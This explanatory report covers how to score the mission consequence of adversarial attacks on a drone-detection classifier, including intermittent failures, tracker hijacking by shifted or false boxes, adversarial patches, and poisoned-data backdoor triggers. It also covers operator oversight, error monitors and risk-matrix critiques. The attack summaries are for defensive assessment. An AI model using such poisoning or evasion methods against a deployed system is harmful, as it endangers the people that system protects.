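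Fan and colleagues also varied the inputs and found that attacks did more harm when the person was less accurate or accepted the AI's answers more readily. The person's accuracy mattered more than the model's.

In a simplified version of the model, the result depends heavily on the assumption that the person is the better judge. If the attacker strikes only the first task and the person stops relying on the AI from then on, the expected number of errors is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. With no attack, the person keeps relying on the AI and the expected number is 2. The attack slightly reduces the pair's expected errors, and it would be strange to credit that improvement in a severity score.

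No human subjects took part, so the results are modelled. Fan and colleagues assume that an attack never deceives the person, although their review mentions altered inputs designed to fool both AI systems and people under time pressure. Among 9,275 papers on such attacks, they counted only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) describes itself as the first study of attacks in settings where a rule assigns cases to a model or an expert. Its experts were also programmed, each right 94% of the time in its own categories.

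### When a score may credit the operator

The battery example shows how much the answer can vary. In this case, the attack cuts detection from 0.90 to 0.60, and repeated looks at the same drone always agree. The example assumes that the operator recognises 90% of the missed drones that he or she checks in time. The 90% comes from the simulation, and nobody has measured it for a battery.

| Missed drones the operator checks in time | Chance of success, healthy | Chance of success, attacked | Loss |
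|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Half | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| All | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

An operator who checks every missed drone almost cancels the attack, but even a skilled operator doesn't help if they check none. How many they check depends largely on the classifier's confidence in its wrong labels. If it calls a drone a bird with a confidence of 0.6, the track goes to review, but at 0.99 it does not. The team also has to include the operator in both the attacked and healthy cases, because including one only in the attacked case would make the attack look harmless.

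A team can reasonably lower a consequence score to account for the operator if it can show that the affected tracks reach the operator, that the operator has time to check them during a raid, and that the check uses evidence the attack hasn't corrupted. The South Korean troops who nearly shot down the Marines' drone met all three conditions when they checked its shape and path.

The catch rate should come from trials in which real crews work under the attack, at the workload it creates. A rate measured at five checks an hour is a poor guide to how the same operator will perform at 40. Until a team has such a figure, it is safer to score the attack as if nobody caught the errors, and to record the operator's possible contribution beside the score as an untested assumption.

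## How should a failure that comes and goes be rated?

Most of the attacks so far made the classifier err at a steady rate. An attack can also make it fail for a few seconds or minutes and work normally the rest of the time. The team should rate such a failure by what it does to a raid, because an attack that causes the base to be lost can have a much lower average failure rate than one that does no harm.

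### Thirty missed frames

Suppose a camera films a drone for 600 frames, or 20 seconds at 30 frames per second, and the classifier misses it in 30 of them (5%). The tracker, the software that joins detections into tracks, can bridge a short gap by predicting where the drone is heading, but it drops the drone after ten misses in a row.

If the misses are scattered at random, the chance that the tracker misses any given ten frames in a row is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion. Such a run could start at any of 591 frames, so the chance of losing the drone during the 20 seconds is about one in 17 billion. If the same 30 misses all fall within one second, the tracker always loses the drone.

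| Arrangement of misses | Share of frames missed | Chance that the tracker loses the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 5% | About 1 in 17 billion |
| Three separate runs of nine, plus three single misses | 5% | 0 |
| One run of 30 | 5% | 1 |
| One run of ten, no other misses | 1.7% | 1 |
| Scattered at random | 40% | About 4% |

Ranking attacks by their average miss rate would mislead a team about the last two rows. The attack that causes misses in 1.7% of frames always breaks the track, while the one that causes misses in 40% rarely does.

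The loss can also last longer than the fault. *Albireo* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in video on small devices, describes how a tracker can delete a confirmed object after a single missed frame. When the detector finds the object again, the tracker may need several more detections before reporting it, so one missed frame can become a gap of several frames.

### Four properties of an intermittent failure

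A rating needs four separate facts about the failure:

- how often it occurs
- how long it lasts each time
- whether it coincides with the moments when the mission depends on the model
- whether operators notice it, and how soon.

Multiplying the first two, frequency and duration, gives the average time lost, so the average doesn't reflect the other two or show how the lost time is divided. A classifier that fails for one second 600 times a day and one that fails once for ten minutes both lose 0.7% of the day. A one-second gap would hardly help a drone that is in view for several minutes, but a whole raid could take place during a ten-minute gap.

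Testers should compare the length of a failure with the longest gap that the rest of the system can bridge. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching a stopped one. Eight consecutive missed detections would have no effect, but the tracker loses the stopped car after the ninth, and a run of 14 leads to a crash.

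The same gap in detection can be harmless at another moment. *The missing link* defines a hazard as a pattern of misses combined with a driving situation. A car waiting to turn left across traffic is in danger if it misses an oncoming vehicle for long enough to start the turn. For the battery, the equivalent would be a run of misses while a drone is within range of the interceptors.

Detectors can also lose and regain sight of a drone when nobody is attacking the model. In *Following the Flow*, Guo, Cai and Quan (2026) tested detectors on recordings of targets that averaged about 7 by 5 pixels. Signals from objects this small are intermittent even when the object moves smoothly. Testers therefore need to know how long the gaps last both before and during the attack.

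### Do missed frames break real trackers?

Early work suggested that hiding an object was a hard way to defeat a tracker. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied tracking software for self-driving cars. At 30 frames per second, the recommended settings keep an object until it has gone undetected for 60 consecutive frames, or two seconds. Jia and colleagues calculated that an attack that only hides the object would have to succeed in more than 98% of frames, a rate no published attack had come near. Even that figure understates the difficulty, because an attack with an independent 98.3% chance of success in each frame would hide the object for all 60 frames of a given run only about 36% of the time.

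Jia and colleagues then found an attack that needed far fewer frames. For a few frames, they erased the box that the detector had drawn around a car and added a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker registered this as movement and followed a car that wasn't there. On 20 video clips, the attack succeeded almost every time when it covered three frames, compared with at most 25% for hiding the car. The false track could last two seconds, and the software ignored the real car for a fifth of a second after detections had returned to normal. Three frames in 600 is an error rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in the scattered example. They altered recorded video and chose the clips by hand, so the success rates may not hold on a road.

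Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether detection errors change how a car drives. They filmed printed stop signs with patches designed to hide them, measured how often detectors missed the signs at each distance, and used those rates in a driving simulator. The most effective patch hid the sign in 71% of frames on average, yet no patch made the car cross a stop line. The patches worked mainly when the sign was far away, and the tracker was still following the sign when the car needed to brake.

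Wang and colleagues redesigned the patches for the distances that affect braking. This raised the violation rate, the share of runs in which the car failed to stop, by about 70 percentage points. Against one detector, the new patch hid the sign in 62% of frames on average, up from 41%, and at 35 miles per hour the car failed to stop in all ten runs, up from none. A severity score based on average success would rank this patch below the 71% patch, which caused no violations.

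Their simulation may understate the danger of the original patches. It dropped detections at random within each distance band, which scatters the misses. Real misses might bunch together because a patch stays on the sign from frame to frame. Repeated looks at a painted drone tend to agree for the same reason.

The tracker's settings also changed the result. With gentle braking, the original patch caused violations in 50% of runs when the tracker dropped objects after five missed frames and 20% when it waited for six. With harder braking, it caused none at either setting. The battery can't simply set a longer wait, though. *Albireo* reports that bridging gaps of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) warns that tuning a tracker to resist hostile movements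 may make it confuse objects more often when there is no attack.

More recent work shows that attacks on the detector alone can break tracking. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) altered 300 consecutive frames from a simulated driving camera. They measured the result with HOTA, a score that combines how well a system detects objects with how consistently it follows each one. With one detector, four trackers' scores fell from 53–56% to 15–17%. With a newer detector, the same trackers' scores fell to about 25–27%.

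This attack filled the picture with false objects instead of hiding real ones. It had little effect in the first few frames, before many false boxes had appeared. An operator would probably notice a screen full of false boxes much sooner than a missing drone. When Wu and colleagues used a single fixed pattern for every frame, many of the false objects were birds or chairs, which driving software can often filter out. Filtering them out would be harder for the battery, because it tracks birds on purpose.

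Results also vary between trackers. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) reports that, on crowded scenes, a hijacking attack lowered one tracker's HOTA from 55.1 to 43.6 but another's only from 59.6 to 58.3. Frame-level errors therefore don't establish how serious an intermittent failure is. Testers have to run the attack against the battery's own tracker, at the settings the crew uses, and record how long each gap lasts.

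### Failures that wait for a trigger

An attacker who poisons a model's training data may be able to plant a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. The model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern the attacker chose, such as a marking, and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

Suppose a stripe on a drone makes the battery's classifier label the drone as a bird. On test drones without the stripe, the detection probability is still 0.90. The battery forms 1,000 tracks a night, or 30,000 a month. If the enemy attacks once that month with ten striped drones, the stripe affects one track in 3,000, and all ten drones get through.

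More testing of the same kind wouldn't help, because a long run of test cases without an error is reassuring only if the cases resemble those in the raid. The Department of Defense's 2024 test manual requires an independent test dataset that the developers never see, which must include new kinds of examples and allow for erroneous inputs. It also requires live-fire testing to include data poisoning. These rules should make the tests harder to cheat, but the dataset will contain the stripe only if somebody thinks to include it.

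To score consequence, the team should assume that the trigger is present and work out what happens to the raid. It should not lower the score because the trigger is rarely active, since the enemy decides when to use it. A trigger can still score below 5. If the stripe only lowered detection from 0.90 to 0.80, the battery would still win about half its raids.

### Measures designed for random faults

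Engineers already have standard measures for equipment that fails now and then. Mean time between failures is the average time a system works before it next fails. Availability is the share of time it is working:

Availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

A classifier that works for 23 hours and 50 minutes and then fails for ten minutes has an availability of 99.3%. A ten-minute raid that begins at a random time of day overlaps the failure if it starts during the failure or in the ten minutes before it, which has a probability of 20/1,440, or 1.4%. Even if every overlap meant defeat, the battery's chance of success would fall only from 0.70 to 0.69. If the enemy could cause the failure and attack at the same moment, that chance would fall to zero, but the availability would still be 99.3%.

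An enemy who can't control when the model fails may still be able to predict it. If the classifier fails every day at dusk, the enemy can learn this by watching and attack at dusk. The team should treat the overlap as random only if it has reason to think the enemy can neither choose nor predict when the model will fail.

Some reliability engineering tools still work. Time to repair matters whatever caused the fault, although the repair may differ. Restarting a computer clears many random faults, but a poisoned model will still have its trigger after a restart. A log of ordinary faults is also useful as a baseline.

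Separate units cannot be assumed to fail independently under attack. If two batteries each fail at random for ten minutes a day, both are down together about 0.005% of the time. But if both run the same poisoned model, one painted pattern can defeat both in the same raid. A record without failures is also weak evidence that a model is sound, because the enemy may be saving the trigger for an important raid.

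Availability also depends on what counts as working. A classifier that is switched on but labels every drone as a bird would have 100% availability if engineers counted only crashes as failures.

### How soon does anyone notice?

The crew can respond to a failure only if it knows the failure has happened. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (Kees, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026) calls missed detections "silent" because they give other sensors no reported object to check.

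Software can monitor for errors, but it raises many false alarms. *TRIM* (2026) tests monitors that look for mistakes by a 3D object detector. The best monitor had a false alarm rate of 24% when catching half of the errors, 64% when catching 90%, and 76% when catching 95%.

Salvi and colleagues found a similar trade-off for missed cars that could lead to a crash. One neural-network monitor intervened needlessly on 77% of the images. Their own monitor did so on 3% but produced no measurable safety gain, which they attribute to testing it in conditions where the detector was already reliable. None of these monitors was tested against an attacker trying to evade it.

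To see how the delay affects the defence, suppose the drones reach the battery one per minute and an attack stops the classifier from recognising any of them. Once the crew notices, it switches to a backup model that the attack doesn't affect. The table shows the chance that at most three drones get through, for a backup as good as the normal classifier and for an older one with a detection probability of 0.80. As in the earlier pessimistic case, repeated looks at the same drone always give the same result.

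| Minutes before the switch | Drones already through | Success with an equally good backup | Success with the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A crew that takes four minutes to notice the failure has lost the raid, however good its backup is. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. To score severity, testers should also measure how long this takes in a realistic raid.

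### Fallback modes and earlier models

The manual also requires test organisations to support monitoring of systems in service, including automatic alerts and the ability to return to earlier versions or "safer modes". A fail-degraded mode keeps part of a system's function after a fault.

Kees and colleagues built a monitor for software that detects pedestrians. It compares each image with the training data on 12 properties, such as brightness, contrast and sharpness. When the image looks unlike the training data, the software lowers the confidence it needs to report a pedestrian. On test images, average recall per image rose from 0.428 to 0.474, and precision fell from 0.996 to 0.984. With a second detector, recall rose from 0.605 to 0.627 and precision fell from 0.366 to 0.349.

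These are small gains, and the first detector still missed more than half of the pedestrians. A team shouldn't lower a consequence score just because a system has a fallback mode. It should calculate the chance of mission success in that mode.

The monitor responds to darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and a faulty shutter. A painted drone in a clear picture would show none of these, so the battery would probably stay in its normal mode. An enemy could also trigger the fallback deliberately by shining a bright light into the battery's camera, which would lower the threshold and might make the classifier report more birds as drones. Kees and colleagues point out that their system would always report a pedestrian if the image were completely corrupted, so the car would never move.

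Returning to an earlier model can remove a hidden trigger if the model dates from before the poisoning, which requires the team to know when that was. Against paint, it helps only if the paint doesn't also fool the earlier model. A result from Wang and colleagues is weak evidence that it may not. They took a patch that other researchers had designed against one type of detector and tried it on their own copy, where it hid the sign in only about 5% of frames. They suggest that a difference in training between the two copies may be the reason.

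The earlier model is also likely to perform worse in ordinary use, particularly against drones that entered service after it was trained. If the battery returned permanently to a model with a detection probability of 0.80, its chance of success would be 0.49 in every raid, whether or not the AI was attacked again.

### When the crew switches the classifier off

A crew may respond to a failure by switching the classifier off and identifying drones by eye. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, the person who stopped relying on the AI had better judgment than it did, so the loss of trust did little harm. But a battery crew may be worse than its classifier at identifying drones, especially at night.

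Suppose the crew recognises 60% of drones by eye, which gives the battery a 0.14 chance of winning each raid without the classifier. The battery faces ten raids in a month, and the classifier fails completely in the first. If the crew keeps using it and it works in the other nine, the battery can expect to win 6.3 raids, compared with 7 if there had been no attack. If the crew switches it off after the first raid, the battery can expect to win about 1.3. The failure itself therefore loses 0.7 expected wins, and switching off the classifier loses about 5 more.

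But switching the classifier off is the right choice if the enemy can repeat the attack. If the classifier failed in every raid, the battery would lose all ten. After one failure, the crew may have no way to tell whether the enemy can repeat it. An enemy could exploit this by causing one obvious failure to persuade the crew to give up a classifier that would have worked from then on.

When an attack causes the crew to switch off the classifier, the consequence score should include that loss, even if better training could have prevented it. The battery is without its classifier whoever switched it off, and the table-top exercise includes the operational team's judgment of what operators would do. The team should count each raid only once, with the classifier either on and failing or off, and should say how long it expects the classifier to stay off.

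How long crews leave the classifier off after a failure is the hardest number to find. False alarms can have the same effect as a real failure. Salvi and colleagues expect that a monitor with many false alarms would make a car hand control back to its driver so often that its driving functions would go largely unused. The manual requires testers to examine the confidence between users and a system, so they could let crews experience a failure in an exercise and record when, or whether, the crews switch the classifier back on. Until a team has such a record, it should calculate the result twice, with the classifier left on and with it switched off, and give both figures to the person who accepts the risk.

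## How can a spread of outcomes become one severity category?

The battery's team can calculate the chance of winning a raid with and without an attack. Each chance summarises many possible raids, in which two drones get through, or five, or all ten. The table-top exercise requires a single consequence score from 1 to 5. The team needs a rule for turning the spread into a score, and two sensible rules can put the same attack at opposite ends of the scale.

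### Two attacks with the same average loss

Two hypothetical attacks target a system that would otherwise always complete its task. Attack A, like a steady loss of accuracy, removes 20% of the system's mission effect every time. Attack B, like a classifier that fails occasionally, removes all of it one time in five and has no effect otherwise.

| Rule | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible outcome | 20% lost | 100% lost |
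| Expected loss | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of losing more than half | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average of the worst tenth of outcomes | 20% lost | 100% lost |
| Whole distribution: chance of losing at least 10%, more than half, everything | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

A team that used expected loss would give both attacks the same score, while one that used the worst credible outcome might give A a 2 and B a 5.

### The worst credible outcome

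Under this rule the team scores the worst plausible outcome. Safety engineers have used it for decades. *MIL-STD-882C*, the 1993 edition of the US Department of Defense's safety standard, based its severity categories on the "worst credible mishap".

The rule works best when no numbers are available. According to the 1993 standard, severity alone is generally enough early in design, when engineers are still trying to eliminate hazards. A team deciding whether to connect a classifier directly to a launcher could reasonably consider only the worst mistake the classifier could make.

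The standard doesn't specify how probable an outcome must be to count as "credible". Most people would call attack B's total loss credible at one time in five, but they might disagree at one time in 500. The battery's literal worst case is the same with or without an attack. The team can get a more useful answer by ignoring outcomes below some probability, but that answer depends on the cut-off. The table assumes that repeated looks at the same drone always agree, and that the attack cuts detection probability from 0.90 to 0.60.

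| Chance below which the team ignores an outcome | Worst case, healthy | Worst case, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 10 drones get through | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 7 |

The next edition, the US Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), changed the phrase to "most reasonable credible mishap". The new wording steers engineers away from far-fetched disasters, but each team still has to decide how unlikely a mishap must be before they can disregard it.

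### Expected loss

The team calculates the expected loss by multiplying each outcome by its probability and adding the results. This method suits a mission that a force repeats many times. Over 100 missions, a force under attack A loses the equivalent of 20 missions. Under attack B it also loses 20 on average, and usually between 12 and 28 if the failures are independent. A headquarters comparing total losses from many attacks over a year could treat A and B as equal with little error.

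The US Air Force uses a related figure alongside the safety standard's matrix. Its airworthiness assessors first find a hazard's category and then determine its "risk impact". For the second step, their bulletin refers them to an attachment on expected future losses.

Expected loss is of little use for judging a single night. A base that can survive a fifth of a raid is never lost to attack A, but attack B leaves it with no defence one time in five. Averaging over many units doesn't help if one hidden trigger works on all of them.

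### The chance of missing the mission threshold

For this rule, the team counts only whether the result falls short of the mission threshold. If the system has to do at least half its job, attack A never causes a failure and attack B causes one in five. But the order depends on the threshold:

- If the mission needs 70% of the normal effect, A never makes it fail and B does so one time in five.
- If the mission needs 90%, A makes it fail every time and B still does so one time in five.

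This is the natural rule for the battery, because its mission has a stated threshold of three drones. It fits less well when a mission has no clear pass mark. A surveillance flight that brings back 79% of the planned images is almost as useful as one that brings back 81%, but an 80% threshold would count the first as a failure and the second as a success.

Another weakness is that every failure counts the same. A raid in which four drones get through and a raid in which all ten do each count as one failed mission, though the second could kill many more people.

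Thresholds also make it hard to judge combined attacks from their separate scores. Suppose two attacks each remove 20 points of effect, and the mission needs 70%. Neither attack alone causes a failure, but together they leave 60% and the mission always fails. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists conditions that Artzner and colleagues proposed in 1999 for a well-behaved measure of risk. One is that two risks together should score no more than the sum of their separate scores. Here each attack scores 0 alone but the two score 1 together, which violates that condition.

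That is a reason to score likely pairs of attacks as well as single ones, rather than to reject the rule, because the pair really does more harm than the two attacks taken separately. A risk matrix won't reveal the need to score pairs, because it handles issues one at a time and doesn't show the overall exposure, as the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns.

### The average of the worst tenth

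Suppose the team lists all possible outcomes from worst to best, keeps the worst 10% by probability, and averages their losses. Attack A always causes a 20% loss, so its worst 10% of outcomes average 20%. Attack B causes a total loss in 20% of cases, so its worst 10% are all total losses and average 100%. Banks use a measure of this type, called expected shortfall.

The rule is most useful when a rare disaster can't be undone, such as when drones destroy launchers that the battery needs for the next raid. Unlike a threshold, it also accounts for how severe the bad outcomes are.

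But the team learns nothing about the other nine tenths of outcomes. An attack that destroyed the system every time would also score 100%, so on this rule attack B looks as severe as a complete and permanent shutdown. The choice of a tenth matters too:

| Share of outcomes averaged | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst tenth | 20% | 100% |
| Worst quarter | 20% | 80% |
| Worst half | 20% | 40% |
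| All | 20% | 20% |

The rule ranges from close to the worst case to the expected loss. For the battery, it adds almost no information beyond the expected loss. The attack raises the average number of drones that get through from 2.8 to 5.2, and the average in the worst tenth of raids from about 5.4 to 7.9. Both rise by about two and a half drones because the attack makes nearly all raids worse by a similar amount.

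### The whole distribution, in nested categories

The team can also keep the whole spread and report the chance of each level of loss. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a way to do this for public weather warnings, using a method from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology and the example of heavy rain in Sydney. The severity boundaries are fixed first: moderate rain is more than 100 mm in 24 hours, severe is more than 150 mm and extreme is more than 200 mm. The forecaster gives a probability for each level, and each probability falls into one of four bands, from unlikely to very likely. A grid assigns a warning colour to each pair of severity and likelihood, and the forecaster issues the highest of the resulting warnings.

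Their categories are nested, so "moderate" means moderate or worse and includes severe and extreme rain. To show why, they compare two forecasts under a scheme where the categories don't overlap and any chance under 10% brings no warning. Forecast A gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. Forecast B gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. Only forecast B produces a yellow warning, although forecast A has a 27% chance of at least moderate rain, more than twice that of B. With nested categories, forecast A's chance for the moderate category is the full 27%.

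A team scoring an attack could make the same mistake. If it recorded "four or five drones get through" separately from "six or seven" and "eight or more", an attack that spread its harm across all three could look mild in each. The nested version for the battery is:

| Outcome of a ten-drone raid | Healthy | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more drones get through (mission fails) | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 6 or more | 0.03 | 0.43 |
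| 8 or more | Under 0.01 | 0.07 |

This rule discards the least information and is the only one that shows both how often and how badly the mission fails. It also needs the most data, and it doesn't produce a single score until the team adds a further rule. The team could take the highest level of loss that has at least a 10% chance, which puts in writing the kind of probability cut-off that the word "credible" leaves unstated. Attack A would then rate as a loss of at least 10%, and attack B as a total loss. With a 25% cut-off, A's rating would stay the same, but B would rate as no loss.

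The best choice for the battery is probably to score its chance of missing the threshold and report the nested table alongside that score. The threshold matches what the commander has asked of the battery, and the table shows whether its defeats are narrow or total.

### Counting the one in five once

Attack B's one in five can go into the likelihood score or the consequence score. A team that puts it in both will understate the attack by a factor of five. Suppose an enemy definitely attempts attack B:

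| Where the team counts the one in five | Chance of the effect | Loss given the effect | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.2 | 100% | 20% |
| Consequence only | 1 | 20% on average | 20% |
| Both | 0.2 | 20% on average | 4% |
| Neither | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The double count is easy to make because different people assign the two scores. In the table-top exercise, the leader of the opposing team might lower the likelihood because the attack "usually does nothing", and the leader of the operational team might lower the consequence for the same reason. Neither would see a mistake in their own score.

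A team can prevent this by splitting the risk into three quantities before anyone scores it:

1. the chance that an enemy attempts the attack
2. the chance that an attempt produces a stated effect on the model, such as a fall in detection probability to 0.60
3. the mission loss given that effect.

The exercise's likelihood score measures only the chance of the effect, and its consequence score measures only the mission loss. If the enemy attempts the attack in half of all raids, the attempt works four times in ten, and the effect lowers the battery's chance of success by 0.56, then the attack lowers that chance by an average of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.56, or about 0.11, per raid.

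Attack B's one in five can be part of either the chance of the effect or the consequence, depending on when chance decides the outcome. Suppose an attacker tries once to tamper with the model before ten raids. If the tampering works one time in five and then disables the model for good, the one in five is the chance of the effect, and the consequence is total loss. If the tampering always works and the model then fails in one raid out of five, the one in five is part of the consequence. The system loses two raids on average in both cases, but the chance that it loses at least one is 20% in the first case and 89% in the second.

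A scoring method can also leave the chance that a hazard leads to a mishap out of both scores. In the 1993 safety standard, the severity category described the worst credible mishap, but the probability level described the chance that the hazard would be created. Suppose a hazard arises in one system in ten, and one such hazard in 100 kills somebody. Under that wording, an engineer would pair "catastrophic" with one in ten, although only one system in 1,000 would cause a death. The 2000 edition pairs the mishap's severity with the probability of the mishap itself, which is one in 1,000 in this example.

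The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a fire, which can cause no harm or several deaths. It can be hard to choose which pair of likelihood and consequence to plot for such an issue. The ministry also warns of "accident splitting", in which an analyst defines one issue as two or more accidents that each appear to carry less risk. For example, a team might list an attack on the classifier once for day raids and once for night raids, and give each entry half the likelihood. Each entry could then fall into a lower cell of the grid, although the total risk hasn't changed.

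### Scoring the battery step by step

The procedure below is notional, and so are its numbers.

**1. The operational team agrees on the mission and its threshold before anyone calculates the effect of an attack on the AI.** Here, ten drones attack, the battery has one interceptor for each drone it recognises, and the mission fails if more than three get through.

**2. Fix the category boundaries.** The team grades the fall in the chance of success, and ties each step to something the commander would do differently:

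| Score | Fall in the chance of success | Commander's likely response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.02 | None |
| 2 | 0.02 up to 0.10 | Note it and carry on |
| 3 | 0.10 up to 0.30 | Post extra lookouts |
| 4 | 0.30 up to 0.60 | Ask for a second battery |
| 5 | 0.60 or more | Stop relying on the battery |

The responses give the team a reason to put a boundary in one place rather than another. Taggart and Wilke similarly recommend settling warning criteria with the people who use the warnings.

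The team grades the fall in the chance of success, which is a better measure than the share of success lost because it shows how many more raids the battery loses. Against 20 drones, the attack lowers the chance of success from 0.15 to under 0.01. This removes more than nine tenths of the battery's successes, but adds only about 15 losses per 100 raids. However, an attack on a battery that starts at 0.15 can never score above 3, so the team needs a raid that the healthy battery usually wins.

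The third step is to calculate the chance of success with and without the attack. Both calculations must use the same raid, interceptors and crew. If repeated looks at a drone always agree, the attack lowers the chance of success from 0.70 to 0.14.

**4. Assign the category.** The fall is 0.56, so the score is 4. The team then repeats the steps for harm to friendly aircraft and civilians, with separate boundaries.

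**5. Record the conditions and the uncertainty.** An entry might read:

> The attack scores 4 for consequence because it lowers the chance of success against ten drones from 0.70 to 0.14. These figures assume that repeated looks at a drone always agree and that operators correct no errors. The score would be 3 if looks were independent, and 5 if they were independent until the attack made them agree on some drones. Nobody has measured how much looks agree.

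The test team can see from the entry what to measure next. Test results would add sampling error to both chances, and the record should include that too. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests showing such uncertainty on the matrix with error bars instead of a single point, which can help senior managers understand it.

Fixing the boundaries first can make the estimates less honest if the analysts know them. The same guidance warns that experts who know the matrix may choose estimates that keep a risk low enough to escape management's attention. For example, an analyst who knows that 0.60 is the boundary for a 5 may be tempted to estimate 0.59. The control team could set the boundaries in advance and withhold them until the analysts have submitted their calculations.

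### Moving a boundary

Suppose a different control team had set the two highest boundaries 0.10 lower, so that a 4 starts at 0.20 and a 5 at 0.50. The attacks below come from earlier sections, and the falls are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Attack | Chance of success | Fall | Score, first boundaries | Score, lower boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection cut to 0.60, looks independent | 0.88 to 0.77 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |
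| Detection cut to 0.80, looks always agree | 0.70 to 0.49 | 0.22 | 3 | 4 |
| Five times as many false alarms, 40 interceptors | 0.70 to 0.16 | 0.54 | 4 | 5 |
| Detection cut to 0.60, looks always agree | 0.70 to 0.14 | 0.56 | 4 | 5 |
| Paint that defeats every look at a third of the drones | 0.88 to 0.23 | 0.65 | 5 | 5 |

The lower boundaries change three of the five scores, although the attacks are the same. The order never reverses, because a larger fall can't score lower than a smaller one. But three attacks now tie at 5, so a program with money for only one test would have to choose between them on other grounds.

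A small measurement error can change a score, just as moving a boundary can. The first attack in the table lowers the chance of success by 0.105, just enough for a 3. If the attacked classifier's detection probability were 0.61 instead of 0.60, the fall would be 0.096 and the score would be 2. Krisper describes a similar problem in the car industry, where safety engineers add three ratings to place each hazard in a class. Lowering a borderline rating by one point could move a product from class D to class C and halve its development effort.

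The practical remedy is to keep the fall itself next to the score. Anyone reading "3 (0.105)" can see that the rating is fragile.

### Cox's case against risk matrices

The consequence score is mainly used in a risk matrix, which combines it with likelihood. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) describes a widespread belief that a matrix's labels reflect an underlying numerical ranking. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found mathematically that they often don't. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten.

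Part of the reason is that one cell can hold very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. When neighbouring bands on both axes differ by a factor of ten, as the UK Ministry of Defence says they typically do on numerical scales, the risk within one cell can vary by a factor of 100. The battery's scale has narrower bands, but falls of 0.31 and 0.59 both still score a 4.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses the 1993 safety standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating. The small spills count as negligible and the large one as marginal or critical, so the large spill gets the higher risk rating. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much. The example assumes that only the total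 matters, and an engineer might reasonably worry more about ten pounds of fuel spilled at once.

Cox's most serious criticism concerns hazards whose severity goes down as their frequency goes up. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain it with a four-cell grid. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, with "high" starting at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 then has frequency 0.65 and a risk, frequency times severity, of 0.065. It falls in a medium cell because its frequency is high. A hazard with severity 0.3 has frequency 0.45 and a risk of 0.135, more than twice as much, but it falls in the low cell because its severity and frequency are both low. Under this relationship, every hazard strictly inside a medium cell carries less risk than every hazard strictly inside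 the low cell. The grid therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, while random ranking would get about half of them right.

Attacks on AI could well follow a similar pattern. An attack that stops a classifier from detecting anything is probably harder to carry out than one that lowers its detection rate by a few points, so the attacks with the highest consequence scores may tend to have the lowest likelihood scores.

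Krisper also objects to doing arithmetic with the scores. They give only an order, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. On the battery's scale, the middle of band 4 is a fall of 0.45 and the middle of band 2 is a fall of 0.06, which makes the 4 more than seven times as bad. A team that multiplied likelihood by consequence would give the same risk score to likelihood 4 with consequence 2 as to likelihood 2 with consequence 4.

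The need for consistency also limits how the grid can be coloured. Krisper reports that Cox set three conditions for a consistent matrix. One is that a small change in the inputs should never move a hazard straight from the lowest risk level to the highest. With evenly spaced scales and three risk levels, only two colourings of a five-by-five grid meet all three conditions. The battery's scale isn't evenly spaced, so its team couldn't simply reuse either one.

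### What the defenders say

Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, accepts that matrices can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased, or have an agenda. But he argues that matrices keep a workshop focused, give some consistency, and start discussions that can be more useful than the rating. In a later reply to the critics, Talbot compares their work to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug. He objects that they analyse a badly defined matrix apart from the information that people put into it, and adds that many readers think Cox's article condemns matrices more broadly than it does. Cox's abstract supports this last point, since in it he recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

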